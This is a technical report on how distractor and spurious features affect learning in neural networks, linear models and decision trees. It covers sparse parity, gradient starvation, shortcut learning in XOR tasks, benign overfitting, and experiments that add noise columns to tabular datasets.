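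The query bound proves that parity is hard to learn for some methods, but not for all. A program that looks at individual examples can treat each one as an equation in odd-even arithmetic and solve the equations together, which takes only about as many examples as there are inputs. This method fails when some labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict one another. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm learns sparse parity from noisy labels substantially faster than trying every set of *k* inputs, in that the exponent in the running time still grows in proportion to *k*. Researchers conjecture that no such algorithm exists, but this has not been proved.

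### How networks search for a hidden parity

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of *k* = 2 to 4 inputs hidden among *d* = 10 to 30. Every kind reached perfect accuracy in some runs, though not all. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of *d*, with an exponent that increased with *k*. Accuracy stayed close to guessing for most of the training, then rose abruptly.

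Barak and colleagues found evidence that the network makes steady progress during the long plateau rather than searching at random until it gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million short experiments did. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's initial weights and very little on which examples it saw. In their mathematical analysis, they found that the gradient differs slightly between relevant inputs and distractors. Training amplifies this difference step by step, long before it affects accuracy, so flat accuracy does not mean that the network has learned nothing.

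A network may be unable to start this process. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) converts the query bounds into bounds on a network's initial "effective width", which is the number of different responses its units give rather than the number of units. Below a threshold, different parities all produce a gradient of zero, so a learner that only follows the gradient cannot make progress towards any of them. The threshold grows with the number of possible sets of *k* inputs, so adding distractors can require a larger network as well as longer training.

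Parity is an extreme case, because in most tasks each relevant feature has some correlation with the label by itself, so a learner can test *d* features one at a time instead of testing combinations. Parity becomes easier if the inputs are unbalanced. Suppose each switch is up 75% of the time and the label is "even" when an even number of the three relevant switches are down. The label is then "even" 62.5% of the time when a given relevant switch is up and 37.5% of the time when it is down, while a distractor's position makes no difference. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites several works that prove such shifts in the mean can make learning easier. These shifts affect the relevant inputs as well as the distractors, so the results do not imply that a large mean in the distractors alone helps.

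### Why some learners tolerate more distractors

Littlestone's main contribution was Winnow, an algorithm that can learn despite many distractors without listing every hypothesis. It learns rules such as "yes if any of these *k* inputs is on". Every input starts with a weight of 1, and Winnow predicts "yes" if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than *d*/2, where *d* is the total number of inputs. After a wrong "no", it doubles the weights of the inputs that were on, and after a wrong "yes", it sets them to zero. A relevant input's weight is never set to zero, because the correct answer is "yes" whenever that input is on.

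If a rule depends on *k* of *d* inputs, Winnow makes at most 2*k* log₂ *d* + 2 mistakes, in whatever order the examples arrive. For a rule on 3 inputs, the limit is 61 mistakes when there are 1,000 inputs and 121 when there are a million. The number stays low because Winnow doubles its weights, so a weight that starts at 1 needs only about 9 doublings to reach a threshold of 500. The perceptron, an older algorithm, adds a fixed amount to weights instead of multiplying them, and Littlestone cites evidence that its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of distractors.

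Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, found a similar difference between two ways of penalising large weights. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. One weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1 both have an L2 penalty of 1, but the L1 penalty is 1 for the single weight and 10 for the hundred small ones. L1 therefore discourages a model from relying on many features that each fit slightly by chance.

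Logistic regression predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of features. Ng proved that the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features under an L1 penalty, but can grow linearly under an L2 penalty. In his experiment with 100 examples and one relevant feature, the error under L1 stayed low even with 1,000 features, while the error under L2 approached 50%, the level of guessing.

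The proof for L2 relies on *rotational invariance*. Rotating a dataset replaces its features with mixtures of them. A learner is rotationally invariant if it makes the same predictions when all the training and test data are rotated. Such a learner does not favor rules that use one original feature over rules that use a mixture, so it must find the right direction among *d* dimensions from the data alone. Ng proved that for any such learner, some problem with only one relevant feature requires a number of examples at least proportional to *d*.

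Ng counts neural networks among these learners if their initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as the normal distribution. His result is a worst case, so it doesn't imply that every task needs that many training examples. It applies most directly to networks that connect every input to every unit in the first layer and train by plain gradient descent. Convolutional networks are not rotationally invariant, because each unit looks at a small patch of an image and so treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. Training with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, also breaks the invariance.

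### The mean and variance of distractor values

The values of distractors can matter as much as their number. The calculation below is original to this report and follows a single step of gradient descent in logistic regression, starting from weights of zero.

Suppose there are *n* training examples, half labeled +1 and half labeled −1. Each example has one true feature, which always equals the label, and *p* distractors, which are independent of the label and of one another. Each distractor has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*.

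With all weights at zero, the model gives both labels a probability of one half. The first step then makes each weight proportional to the average, over the training examples, of the label times the feature's value. For the true feature, this product is always 1, so its weight is 1 in suitable units. For a distractor, the mean *m* cancels because half the labels are negative, leaving a stray weight that averages zero over possible training sets and has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*.

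On a new example, the true feature pushes the output by 1 towards the right label. Each distractor adds its stray weight times its new value, a push with a typical size of (*s*/√*n*) × √(*m*² + *s*²). The pushes are as likely to point one way as the other, so the typical size of their total grows with √*p* rather than *p*. Dividing the true feature's push by this total gives

signal-to-noise ratio = √(*n*/*p*) / (*s* √(*m*² + *s*²)).

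With many distractors, their total is roughly normally distributed, so accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below this ratio. The table gives the results for 400 training examples. The last column applies after centring (subtracting each distractor's mean from its values) and rescaling (dividing them by their standard deviation).

| Distractors (*p*) | Mean (*m*) | Standard deviation (*s*) | Ratio | Accuracy | Accuracy after centring and rescaling |
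|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 98% | 98% |
| 400 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 84% |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 98% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 81% | 98% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 58% | 98% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | over 99.9% | 84% |

Doubling the distractors' standard deviation, *s*, reduces accuracy more than quadrupling their number, *p*. When the mean is zero, the noise grows with the square of *s*, because larger values increase both the stray weights and their effect. Restoring the original accuracy takes four times as many examples after quadrupling *p*, but sixteen times as many after doubling *s*. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to *p*, which agrees with Ng's theorem because this single step is rotationally invariant.

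A large mean instead pushes all the predictions towards one label, and chance patterns in the training set determine which label. Distractors that never vary (*s* = 0) receive no weight and do no harm, however large their mean.

That last result depends on exactly balanced labels. Suppose 210 of the 400 examples are positive and 190 negative, and there are 100 distractors with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The mean no longer cancels, so each distractor gains an extra weight of about 0.05. Together, these extra weights add about 5 to the model's output on every new example, while the true feature adds or subtracts only 1, so the model labels nearly everything positive. Centring the distractors removes this shift as well.

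Rescaling can also lower accuracy. In the table's last row, the distractors vary less than the true feature, so their small values limit their effect on the model. Rescaling removes that limit, and accuracy falls from over 99.9% to 84%. In practice nobody knows in advance which features are distractors, and rescaling gives every feature the same influence at the start, which helps only when the distractors happen to have large values.

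The spread of the distractor count can also vary in the model, and the puzzle experiments left the effect of this spread unclear. Consider two datasets with 200 possible distractors. Each distractor has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when it is present, and the value zero when it is absent. In the first dataset, every example contains 100 distractors, but which 100 varies between examples. In the second, half the examples contain none and half contain all 200. The mean count is 100 in both, and the stray weights have the same typical size. With 200 training examples, accuracy is 98% in the first dataset and 96% in the second. With 50 examples, it is 84% in the first and 88% in the second.

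Spread in the count therefore lowers accuracy slightly when the model is nearly perfect and raises it when the model is less accurate. For small spreads, the effect reverses at about 96% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues' network scored between 52% and 81% in the experiments for which they give figures, so this model predicts that spread would raise its accuracy. If their "divergence" does mean the spread of the count, stray weights alone would not explain why it lowered accuracy. A more likely cause is that the network learns something different from more varied puzzles.

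The calculation has severe limits. It covers only one training step, and further steps can undo much of the damage. For example, linear regression trained to completion on this data would recover the true pattern exactly whenever examples outnumber features, because the true feature fits every label without error. The formula therefore describes how distractors disturb early learning, or learning that stops early, but does not determine the final result of training. Distractors that vary together would also do more harm than the formula predicts, because their effects would not cancel. The model has no hidden layers, so it cannot represent how a network builds new features from its inputs. It also omits spurious features, which can do a different kind of harm by suppressing the weight on the true feature.

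### When extra inputs stop mattering

Recent theory identifies conditions under which the amount of data a learner needs depends on the number of relevant inputs instead of the total. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) studies labels that depend on a single weighted combination of the inputs, possibly through a curved function. An exponent *s*\* is higher when that function makes it harder to start detecting the combination. If only *k* of the *d* inputs have non-zero weights and *k* is well below √*d*, a form of gradient descent designed for such cases needs about *k* to the power *s*\* examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

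With 10 relevant inputs among 10,000 and an exponent of 2, the method needs about 100 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas a method that doesn't use sparsity needs about 10,000. No statistical-query method can do substantially better than 100. The method needs fewer examples because it has a built-in inductive bias towards rules with few inputs. An ordinary network doesn't necessarily have this bias.

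Cornacchia and Massoulié obtain a similar independence from *d* without telling the network which inputs matter or that the rule is sparse. In their model, a few hidden on-off variables determine the label, and every input is a noisy copy of one of them. For instance, the activity of thousands of genes might rise and fall together because a few biological processes control them. The number of examples needed is at most proportional to (log *d*)² × *d* / *v*, where *v* measures the total signal across all inputs. If each new input carries as much signal as the old ones, *v* grows in proportion to *d*, so the bound grows only as (log *d*)².

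Distractors, by contrast, add to *d* in this formula but not to *v*, so the bound rises roughly in proportion to their number. With enough of them, the data would fail the theorem's requirement that *v* be at least a fixed fraction of *d*. Cornacchia and Massoulié's result therefore explains how a network can cope with thousands of redundant inputs, but gives no guarantee when thousands of inputs are irrelevant.

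*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) gives a broader method for estimating how much data a network needs. Under this method, the number of examples at which a network begins to learn is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that a network with random weights already resembles the true pattern. Squaring a tiny probability therefore only doubles the number of examples. Because of the same logarithm, picking out one of 161,700 candidates takes only about 7 more bits than picking out one of 1,140. The argument relies on approximations rather than a full proof, and it applies to networks after long training, so it can't be used to estimate how long training takes.

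*Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) studies training time in a much simpler system, a single artificial neuron that learns hidden features from unlabeled inputs. The neuron's random initial weights happen to point slightly towards one of the *K* hidden features. Their largest overlap with any feature is about √(2 ln *K* / *N*), where *N* is the number of inputs. This formula has the same form as the one for the largest chance correlation, but here the chance overlap is useful because it gives learning a direction to follow.

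As inputs are added, this initial overlap shrinks, and the gradient shrinks much faster, as the square or the cube of the overlap in the two cases that Brito analyses. Learning time therefore grows as *N*²/log *K* or *N*³/(log *K*)², so doubling the number of inputs while the number of hidden features stays fixed makes learning take four or eight times as long. Simulations matched the *N*²/log *K* prediction when each added input came with a hidden feature, so the slowdown does not require distractors. Brito suggests that the slowdown may help explain why convolutional networks succeed on images, since each of their units receives only a small patch of the image and so has few inputs.

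## Training theory of how an easy spurious feature suppresses the true pattern

In the one-step calculation for distractors, the true feature received the same weight however many distractors there were. A spurious feature, however, can suppress learning of the true pattern because both lower the same loss. Once the model relies on the spurious feature, little error remains from which to learn the true pattern. Training can therefore produce a model that relies on a shortcut even when the true pattern alone would classify every example correctly.

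### Why scale, correlation and simplicity matter early in training

A logistic regression model has two features. The true feature equals the label, +1 or −1. The spurious feature is +*B* or −*B*, and its sign matches the label in a fraction *α* of examples. Both weights start at zero and change as in the one-step calculation, except that each example now counts in proportion to its error, the probability the model gives the wrong label.

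At the start, every error is ½. In units of the step size, the first update changes the true feature's weight by ½ and the spurious feature's weight by ½*B*(2*α* − 1), where *B* is the spurious feature's scale and *α* is the share of examples in which it agrees with the label. Each weight multiplies its feature's value, so the true feature changes the output by ½ and the spurious feature changes it by ½*B*²(2*α* − 1). With *B* = 3 and 90% agreement, the spurious feature's effect is 3.6, compared with 0.5 for the true feature. Tripling the scale multiplies the spurious effect by nine, while raising the agreement from 90% to 100% increases it by only 25%.

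On minority examples, the two pushes oppose each other, so the first steps make the model worse on these examples whenever *B*²(2*α* − 1) is greater than 1. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a condition of the same form for *linearised* networks, which approximate very wide networks whose weights move so little during training that the output changes in proportion to them. The spurious feature dominates early training when *β*(spurious) × (2*α* − 1) > *β*(true), where *β* is a feature's strength. In the logistic example, strength is the square of the scale. To dominate, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time must have more than 1.25 times the true feature's strength, and one that agrees 60% of the time must have more than five times. When the condition holds, the loss early in training is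 lower than that of a guess on majority examples and higher on minority examples. The theorem does not specify how long this period lasts.

In a neural network, a feature's strength also depends on how easily the network can compute it. A single input that predicts the label produces a useful gradient at once. In the staircase-lamp rule, neither switch predicts the label alone, so the network must first develop hidden units that respond to the combination. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease "availability" and vary it separately from how well a feature predicts the label. They find that a network may prefer the less predictive of two features if that feature is more available. Their theory predicts this bias for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise)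 but not for a linear network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a different measure of availability and finds that it rises with the correlation between feature and label, so on that measure availability and predictiveness are not fully separate.

### Gradient starvation

To see what happens after the first steps in the logistic example, suppose the spurious feature always agrees with the label and *B* = 3. The true feature's weight grows at a rate equal to the average error, which the spurious feature quickly shrinks. The table compares training with and without the spurious feature, with training time measured as the step size times the number of steps. The figures come from solving the equations for very small steps.

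| After 20 units of training | True feature alone | With the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Weight on the true feature | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| Output on an example where the spurious feature is wrong | not applicable | −4.2 (confidently wrong) |

The true feature's weight would still reach 2.9 eventually, but only after about 380 billion units of training instead of 20.

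*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that features present in most examples of a class slow the learning of rarer ones, and named this effect *gradient starvation*. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a linearised network with two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly across the examples. The proof assumes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and a small penalty on large weights.

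They also showed the effect in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Training longer, adding dropout and switching to Adam did not make the network use it.

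If errors shrink because the output becomes large and confident, a penalty on large outputs should leave more error for learning the weaker feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on coloured digits whose colour predicted the label in training but usually pointed to the wrong label in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. On images that contained only the colour, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour, but the penalty had let the network learn the digits' shape as well. They tuned the penalty on the test data, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show how well the penalty would work in practice.

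Starvation can also be useful when the strong feature is the true one, because it can keep the network from learning weaker chance patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this is partly why large networks often generalise well.

### How much counter-evidence is enough

Most spurious features have exceptions. Let *λ* = 1 − *α* be the minority group's share of the examples. The majority examples raise the spurious weight and the minority examples lower it. These effects balance when the spurious feature pushes the output by ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*). The network then learns the true feature at speed 2*λ*(1 − *λ*), compared with ½ at the start of training. The next table assumes the spurious feature is large enough for training to reach this balance almost immediately.

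| Minority share | Learning speed of the true feature, relative to the start | Training until minority examples are classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 2.6 units |
| 10% | 36% | 10 units |
| 1% | 4% | 165 units |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | about 2,200 units |

Without the spurious feature, the model would classify every example correctly after the first step. With it, the minority examples that contradict the feature still eventually correct this linear model, but the delay grows slightly faster than the minority group shrinks. A developer who stops training when average accuracy looks good could easily stop too early, because when the minority share is 1%, a model that follows only the spurious feature is 99% accurate.

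Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, tested a shortcut that was not much simpler than the true pattern. The label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and the shortcut was a single stronger cue that matched the label in about 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. Networks with one hidden layer were right on 96–99% of test examples when the cue agreed with the label and on only 25–38% when it did not. Removing the cue from training raised overall accuracy by 12 to 18 points, to about 80%, so the networks could learn the weak signals, but the cue had reduced the signals' influence.

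### When the true pattern is XOR

In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the true pattern is harder to compute than the spurious feature. Each example consists of *d* bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two bits, the third bit matches the label in all but a share *λ* of the examples, and the other *d* − 3 bits are distractors. Training adjusts both layers of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The analysis divides each hidden unit's incoming weights into parts, including one for XOR, one for the third bit and one for the distractors, and tracks the size of each part through three phases of training.

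**Phase Ia** is very short. Each hidden unit's outgoing weight is positive or negative at random, and training pushes the unit's weight on the third bit towards the same sign. Some of these third-bit weights start with the wrong sign, but all have the right one after about √(log *d* / *d*)/*η* steps, where *η* is the step size.

**Phase Ib** lasts about (log log *d*)/*η* steps. Once the signs match, the outgoing weight and the weight on the third bit speed up each other's growth, so the response to the third bit grows exponentially. The XOR part can grow by a similar percentage at each step, but it starts with a disadvantage of about √*d*, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 inputs. A unit gains information about XOR only from examples where the first two bits decide whether it switches on, and the distractors make these rare. By the end of the phase, the network's predictions follow the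 third bit on almost every example.

**Phase II** takes up most of training. The majority examples now have small errors, so the weight on the third bit grows more slowly. The XOR part almost stops growing because its gradient shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident. This is gradient starvation in a network that can learn new features, a case the linearised theory does not cover.

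The main theorem shows that at the end of Phase II, after at most about (log *d*)/*η* steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as *d* grows. The network does worse than guessing on the minority group because it follows the third bit, which is always wrong there. An earlier proof showed that a network can learn XOR in about this many steps when the third bit is random. A spurious feature can thus prevent the network from learning XOR in the usual number of steps, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it learns XOR later.

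The theorem requires the minority share *λ* to be much smaller than 1/log *d*. This bound falls slowly as *d* grows, from 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.07 for a million, but the theorem gives no exact margin by which *λ* must be below it. The condition matters only in Phase II. The weight on the third bit stops growing when the network assigns the majority examples' labels a probability of about 1 − *λ*, and a very small *λ* keeps training from reaching that point. In a simulation with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and a minority share of 10%, the network went through the predicted phases and the XOR part stayed small.

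LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence, but not a full proof, for the case where the minority share stays constant. When the share was large enough in their simulations, the weight on the third bit rose past its balance point and then fell. Several hidden units learned XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some units then responded to XOR and others to the third bit, so the network still used the spurious feature despite its accuracy on the minority group.

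They also solve a simplified version with one hidden unit. It has the same balance as the logistic example, ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), and the XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*). If that weight starts at 0.01, their formula implies that XOR overtakes the third bit after about 13 units of training for a minority share of 10%, 59 for 1% and 400 for 0.1%. The simplified version predicts that any fixed share delays XOR but never blocks it permanently. This has not been proved for a whole network.

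### Why the preferred feature can change with the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, approach the same competition without following individual training steps. They treat learning as data compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of *N* examples to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a rule and then send whatever information is needed to correct its predictions. The total length in bits is

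cost of describing the rule + *N* × average cost per label.

A simple rule has a short description but may need long corrections for the examples it gets wrong, and these add up as the dataset size *N* grows. The theory predicts that a network uses the rule with the smallest combined length of description and corrections, so the preferred feature switches at a particular dataset size.

Suppose that colour predicts the label imperfectly, that shape predicts it perfectly, and that the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure). If colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, correcting the colour rule's errors takes 0.81 bits per label on average, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,200 examples. The switch comes at about 2,100 examples if agreement is 90%, and at about 12,400 if it is 99%. The network therefore abandons a noisier spurious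 feature sooner, which makes that feature less harmful.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, training small networks to tell digits below 5 from the rest. They varied the dataset size and measured how far accuracy fell when they shuffled the colours or the shapes among the test images. The switching point was the dataset size at which one drop overtook the other. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. As predicted, adding noise to the link between colour and label made the switch happen at a smaller dataset size.

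The result is impressive, but the measure of simplicity depends on the network. To estimate a rule's description length, the researchers trained the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the network's excess loss until it had learned the feature. A "simple" feature is therefore one that the network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features can predict which feature the network will rely on when several are available, but it does not explain why some features take fewer examples to learn.

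The theory also predicts that more data can make a network less reliable. In another version of the task, the researchers changed 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. A watermark showed which of two sources an image came from, and colour predicted the label perfectly once the source was known. To use this rule, a network had to memorise 50 watermarks per source. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the rule based on watermarks and colour when they had enough data. Adding more watermarks delayed the switch.

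### When a network memorises noise instead

A network can also reduce its training errors by memorising the distractors in each example, which leaves just as little error to drive learning of the true pattern. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies when this happens. Each example in the paper has two patches. One contains a fixed signal multiplied by the label, and the other contains *d* random values with standard deviation *σ*, which are the distractors. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise patch, *σ*√*d*.

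The result of training depends on whether the network learns the signal or the noise faster. The signal is the same in every example, so all *n* examples strengthen the network's response to it. Each noise patch occurs in only one example, but it may be much longer than the signal. The hidden units raise their positive inputs to a power *q* greater than 2, which favours whichever patch produces the larger response. If *n* × SNR^*q* is large, where SNR is the ratio of the signal's length to the noise's, the network learns the signal and does well on new data. If it is small, the network memorises the noise, fits the training data just as closely and fails on new data. With *q* = 3 and noise ten times as long as the signal, the threshold between these outcomes is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

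Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the theory to ordinary ReLU units and to data in which a small share of the labels are wrong. The outcome depends on

*n* × (signal length)⁴ / (*σ*⁴ × *d*).

When this quantity is above one threshold, the network's test error stays close to the share of wrong labels, even though the network memorises those labels. When it is below another, the test error is at least 10 percentage points higher than that share. For a signal of length 1 and distractors with mean zero, the quantity equals the square of the signal-to-noise ratio in the one-step calculation. The number of distractors and their standard deviation therefore affect the amount of data needed in the same way as in that calculation. The one-step result thus extends to networks that train until they fit the data, provided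 that inputs greatly outnumber examples.

The exact power of SNR depends on the network and the training method. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a newer type of image network trained on deliberately altered inputs, and finds that overfitting is harmless when *n* × SNR² is large enough.

Zhang and Liu tested experimentally whether distractors harm the network during training or only when it makes predictions. Their networks had 80 relevant inputs, 3,044 irrelevant ones and no spurious cue, and were trained on 8,192 examples. The table gives accuracy on the hardest half of the test examples for three versions of gradient descent.

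| Training | Test | Momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary | irrelevant inputs set to zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weights on irrelevant inputs frozen at their random starting values | all inputs | 71% | 68% | 69% |
| Irrelevant inputs set to zero | irrelevant inputs set to zero | 83% | 80% | 73% |

Removing the distractors only at test time did not help, so they had already changed what the network learned. Freezing their weights during training helped, even though the distractors still reached the hidden units. A race between learning the signal and memorising the noise would produce this result, because frozen weights cannot adapt to the noise. Freezing also cut the number of trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, which might have helped for other reasons. But freezing only the weights on the 2,724 background inputs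 also made most of the weights untrainable, and accuracy stayed at 50%. In a different task with spurious cues, removing every irrelevant and spurious input still left accuracy on the hardest examples near chance, so distracting features were not the only obstacle.

### Where the theories agree and what they assume

In all these theories, features compete to reduce the same training loss, and an early advantage in strength or simplicity can determine which one the network learns first. The network also takes longer to learn the true pattern when the spurious feature is more reliable. The theories differ on what happens after a switch. In the compression account, an ideal learner drops the simpler feature completely, whereas the networks in the XOR simulations kept both features in separate hidden units. Marty and colleagues' own networks also changed gradually, and their theory does not yet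 cover rules that mix features.

The starvation and XOR analyses depend on the minority group's share and the length of training, while the compression account depends on the number of examples. The digit experiments do not fully separate the effects of training length and number of examples, because networks given more examples also took more training steps per pass through the data.

Real networks break several of these theories' assumptions. The linearised theories describe networks whose internal features stay almost fixed, but practical networks build new features as they train. The noise thresholds require far more inputs than examples. For 1,000 examples, Kou and colleagues' result requires more than a million noise inputs, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. The theorems mostly assume plain gradient descent, and other optimisers can behave differently.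 Networks trained with Muon depended most on the cue in Zhang and Liu's voting task but least in another task, where the label depended on pairs of signals and the cue was less reliable. Many networks also begin with weights from earlier training, which may already make a complex true feature easy to use.

The XOR theorem assumes fresh examples at every step, so it may overstate how much counter-evidence helps. Most networks train on the same examples many times and can memorise the few minority examples, which then stop pushing the network towards the true pattern. The XOR analysis excludes this by assumption, and the noise-threshold models contain no spurious feature, so neither predicts how often it happens.

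## Experiments that add noise columns to tables of data

A table has one row per example and one column per feature, such as a list of loans with each borrower's age and income. Researchers can add a column of random numbers without changing the other columns, the labels, or the true pattern that connects them. In the puzzle experiments, a distractor could also do harm by making the relevant attribute harder to see. A noise column doesn't obscure the other features, so researchers can use tables to test distractors on real data without this side effect.

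Researchers usually fill a noise column with random draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution or with a copy of an existing column whose values have been shuffled among the rows. A shuffled copy keeps the original's distribution but loses its link to the label. Removing weak columns is a less clean test than adding noise, because nobody knows the true pattern behind a real table, and a weak column may carry some information.

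### Plain networks compared with decision trees

The main alternatives to neural networks for tabular data are models built from decision trees. A tree makes its prediction through a series of tests, each on a single column, such as whether a borrower's income is above 40,000. A random forest averages many trees, while boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A column that no tree tests has no effect on the prediction. A neural network, by contrast, starts with random weights on every column, so training has to shrink the weights on noise columns.

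Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree-based models with deep learning on 45 datasets, with training sets cut to 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, for each model and dataset. The tree-based models performed better at every tuning budget, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

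To find out why, they ran tests on the classification datasets with numerical columns. These tables already contained many weak columns. Removing the half that a random forest ranked as least important hardly affected the accuracy of boosted trees. Trees trained only on the removed columns predicted poorly, so most of those columns were uninformative rather than duplicates of better ones.

Removing weak columns narrowed the performance gap between plain networks and tree-based models, and adding columns of Gaussian noise widened it. A random forest chose which columns to keep, which should have favored the trees, so the narrower gap is more convincing. One network, the FT-Transformer, was closer to the trees in robustness. It turns each column into a separate vector and uses attention to compute how much each vector should draw on the others.

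Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, repeated the noise test on 12 generally larger datasets. On average, plain networks overfitted the noise more than XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, while the FT-Transformer was about as robust as XGBoost. The drop in performance varied greatly between datasets. When the share of noise columns rose from half to three quarters, which triples their number, the plain network's accuracy fell from 46.6% to 41.7% on the Gesture dataset but only from 96.1% to 95.5% on Covertype.

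Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that attention filters out the noise. The FT-Transformer might also be robust because it gives each column its own vector, which keeps the columns apart at the start. This comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Rotating the columns

Ng's theorem on rotationally invariant learners may explain why noise columns harm plain networks more. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested this idea by randomly rotating their datasets, which replaces every column with a mixture of all the columns.

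Suppose a table contains only income and a column of noise, both on the same scale. A 45-degree rotation produces one column proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. No information is lost, because adding the two new columns recovers income. But a tree can no longer split directly on income, and must approximate that split with many splits on the new columns. A network computes weighted sums in its first layer, so it can undo the rotation in one step.

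Rotation reversed the ranking, so that networks outperformed the tree-based models and a plain network called a ResNet outperformed the FT-Transformer. The ResNet moved up because the other models lost accuracy while its own barely changed. When the researchers removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the other models still lost accuracy, but less than they did with all the columns. Part of the trees' advantage therefore comes from keeping useful columns separate from weak ones.

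Noise columns explain only part of the gap between trees and networks. Grinsztajn and colleagues also smoothed the training labels so that they no longer changed abruptly with the features. This markedly reduced the trees' accuracy but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had been missing irregular patterns in the original data.

Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025) offer a further explanation in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*. They compared a plain network with XGBoost row by row and found that the network fell furthest behind on rows where the features leave the answer very uncertain. They also studied embeddings, layers that turn each number into a vector before the network mixes the columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues had suggested that embeddings help by breaking rotational invariance. Kartashev and colleagues found that embeddings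 help most on the uncertain rows.

One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. With all the pixel values, embeddings lowered a network's accuracy from 58.3% to 57.2%. When the researchers kept only 50 randomly chosen pixel values, which makes the label much less certain, embeddings raised accuracy from 47.5% to 48.7%. Both versions contain the same kind of column, so breaking rotational invariance does not by itself explain the reversal.

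The two explanations may be connected. A network has to use accidental details of a row to fit a label that the relevant features cannot predict, and noise columns add more of these details.

### A particle-physics test with very few true signals

Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Roots*, studied a task that combines noise columns with very uncertain labels. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider look for new particles without knowing in advance what traces they leave. One method trains a model to distinguish collisions in a region that might contain a new particle from background collisions. In the simulated data, only 772 of about 120,000 collisions in that region came from the new particle, so for more than 99% of them the label does not correspond to any real difference from the background.

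The researchers scored a model by the share of true signals it keeps, divided by the square root of the share of background it keeps. A model that keeps everything scores 1. A model that keeps 30% of the signals and 0.04% of the background scores 15, the best score that boosted trees reached with four physical features.

Adding five columns of Gaussian noise cut the neural network's best score to below 4. With ten, no training run scored much above 2. Boosted trees kept much of their performance with ten noise columns and still did better than chance with up to 50. But the scores of three other tree-based methods, including a random forest, also dropped sharply with ten, so splitting on one column at a time is not enough to make a model robust to noise columns.

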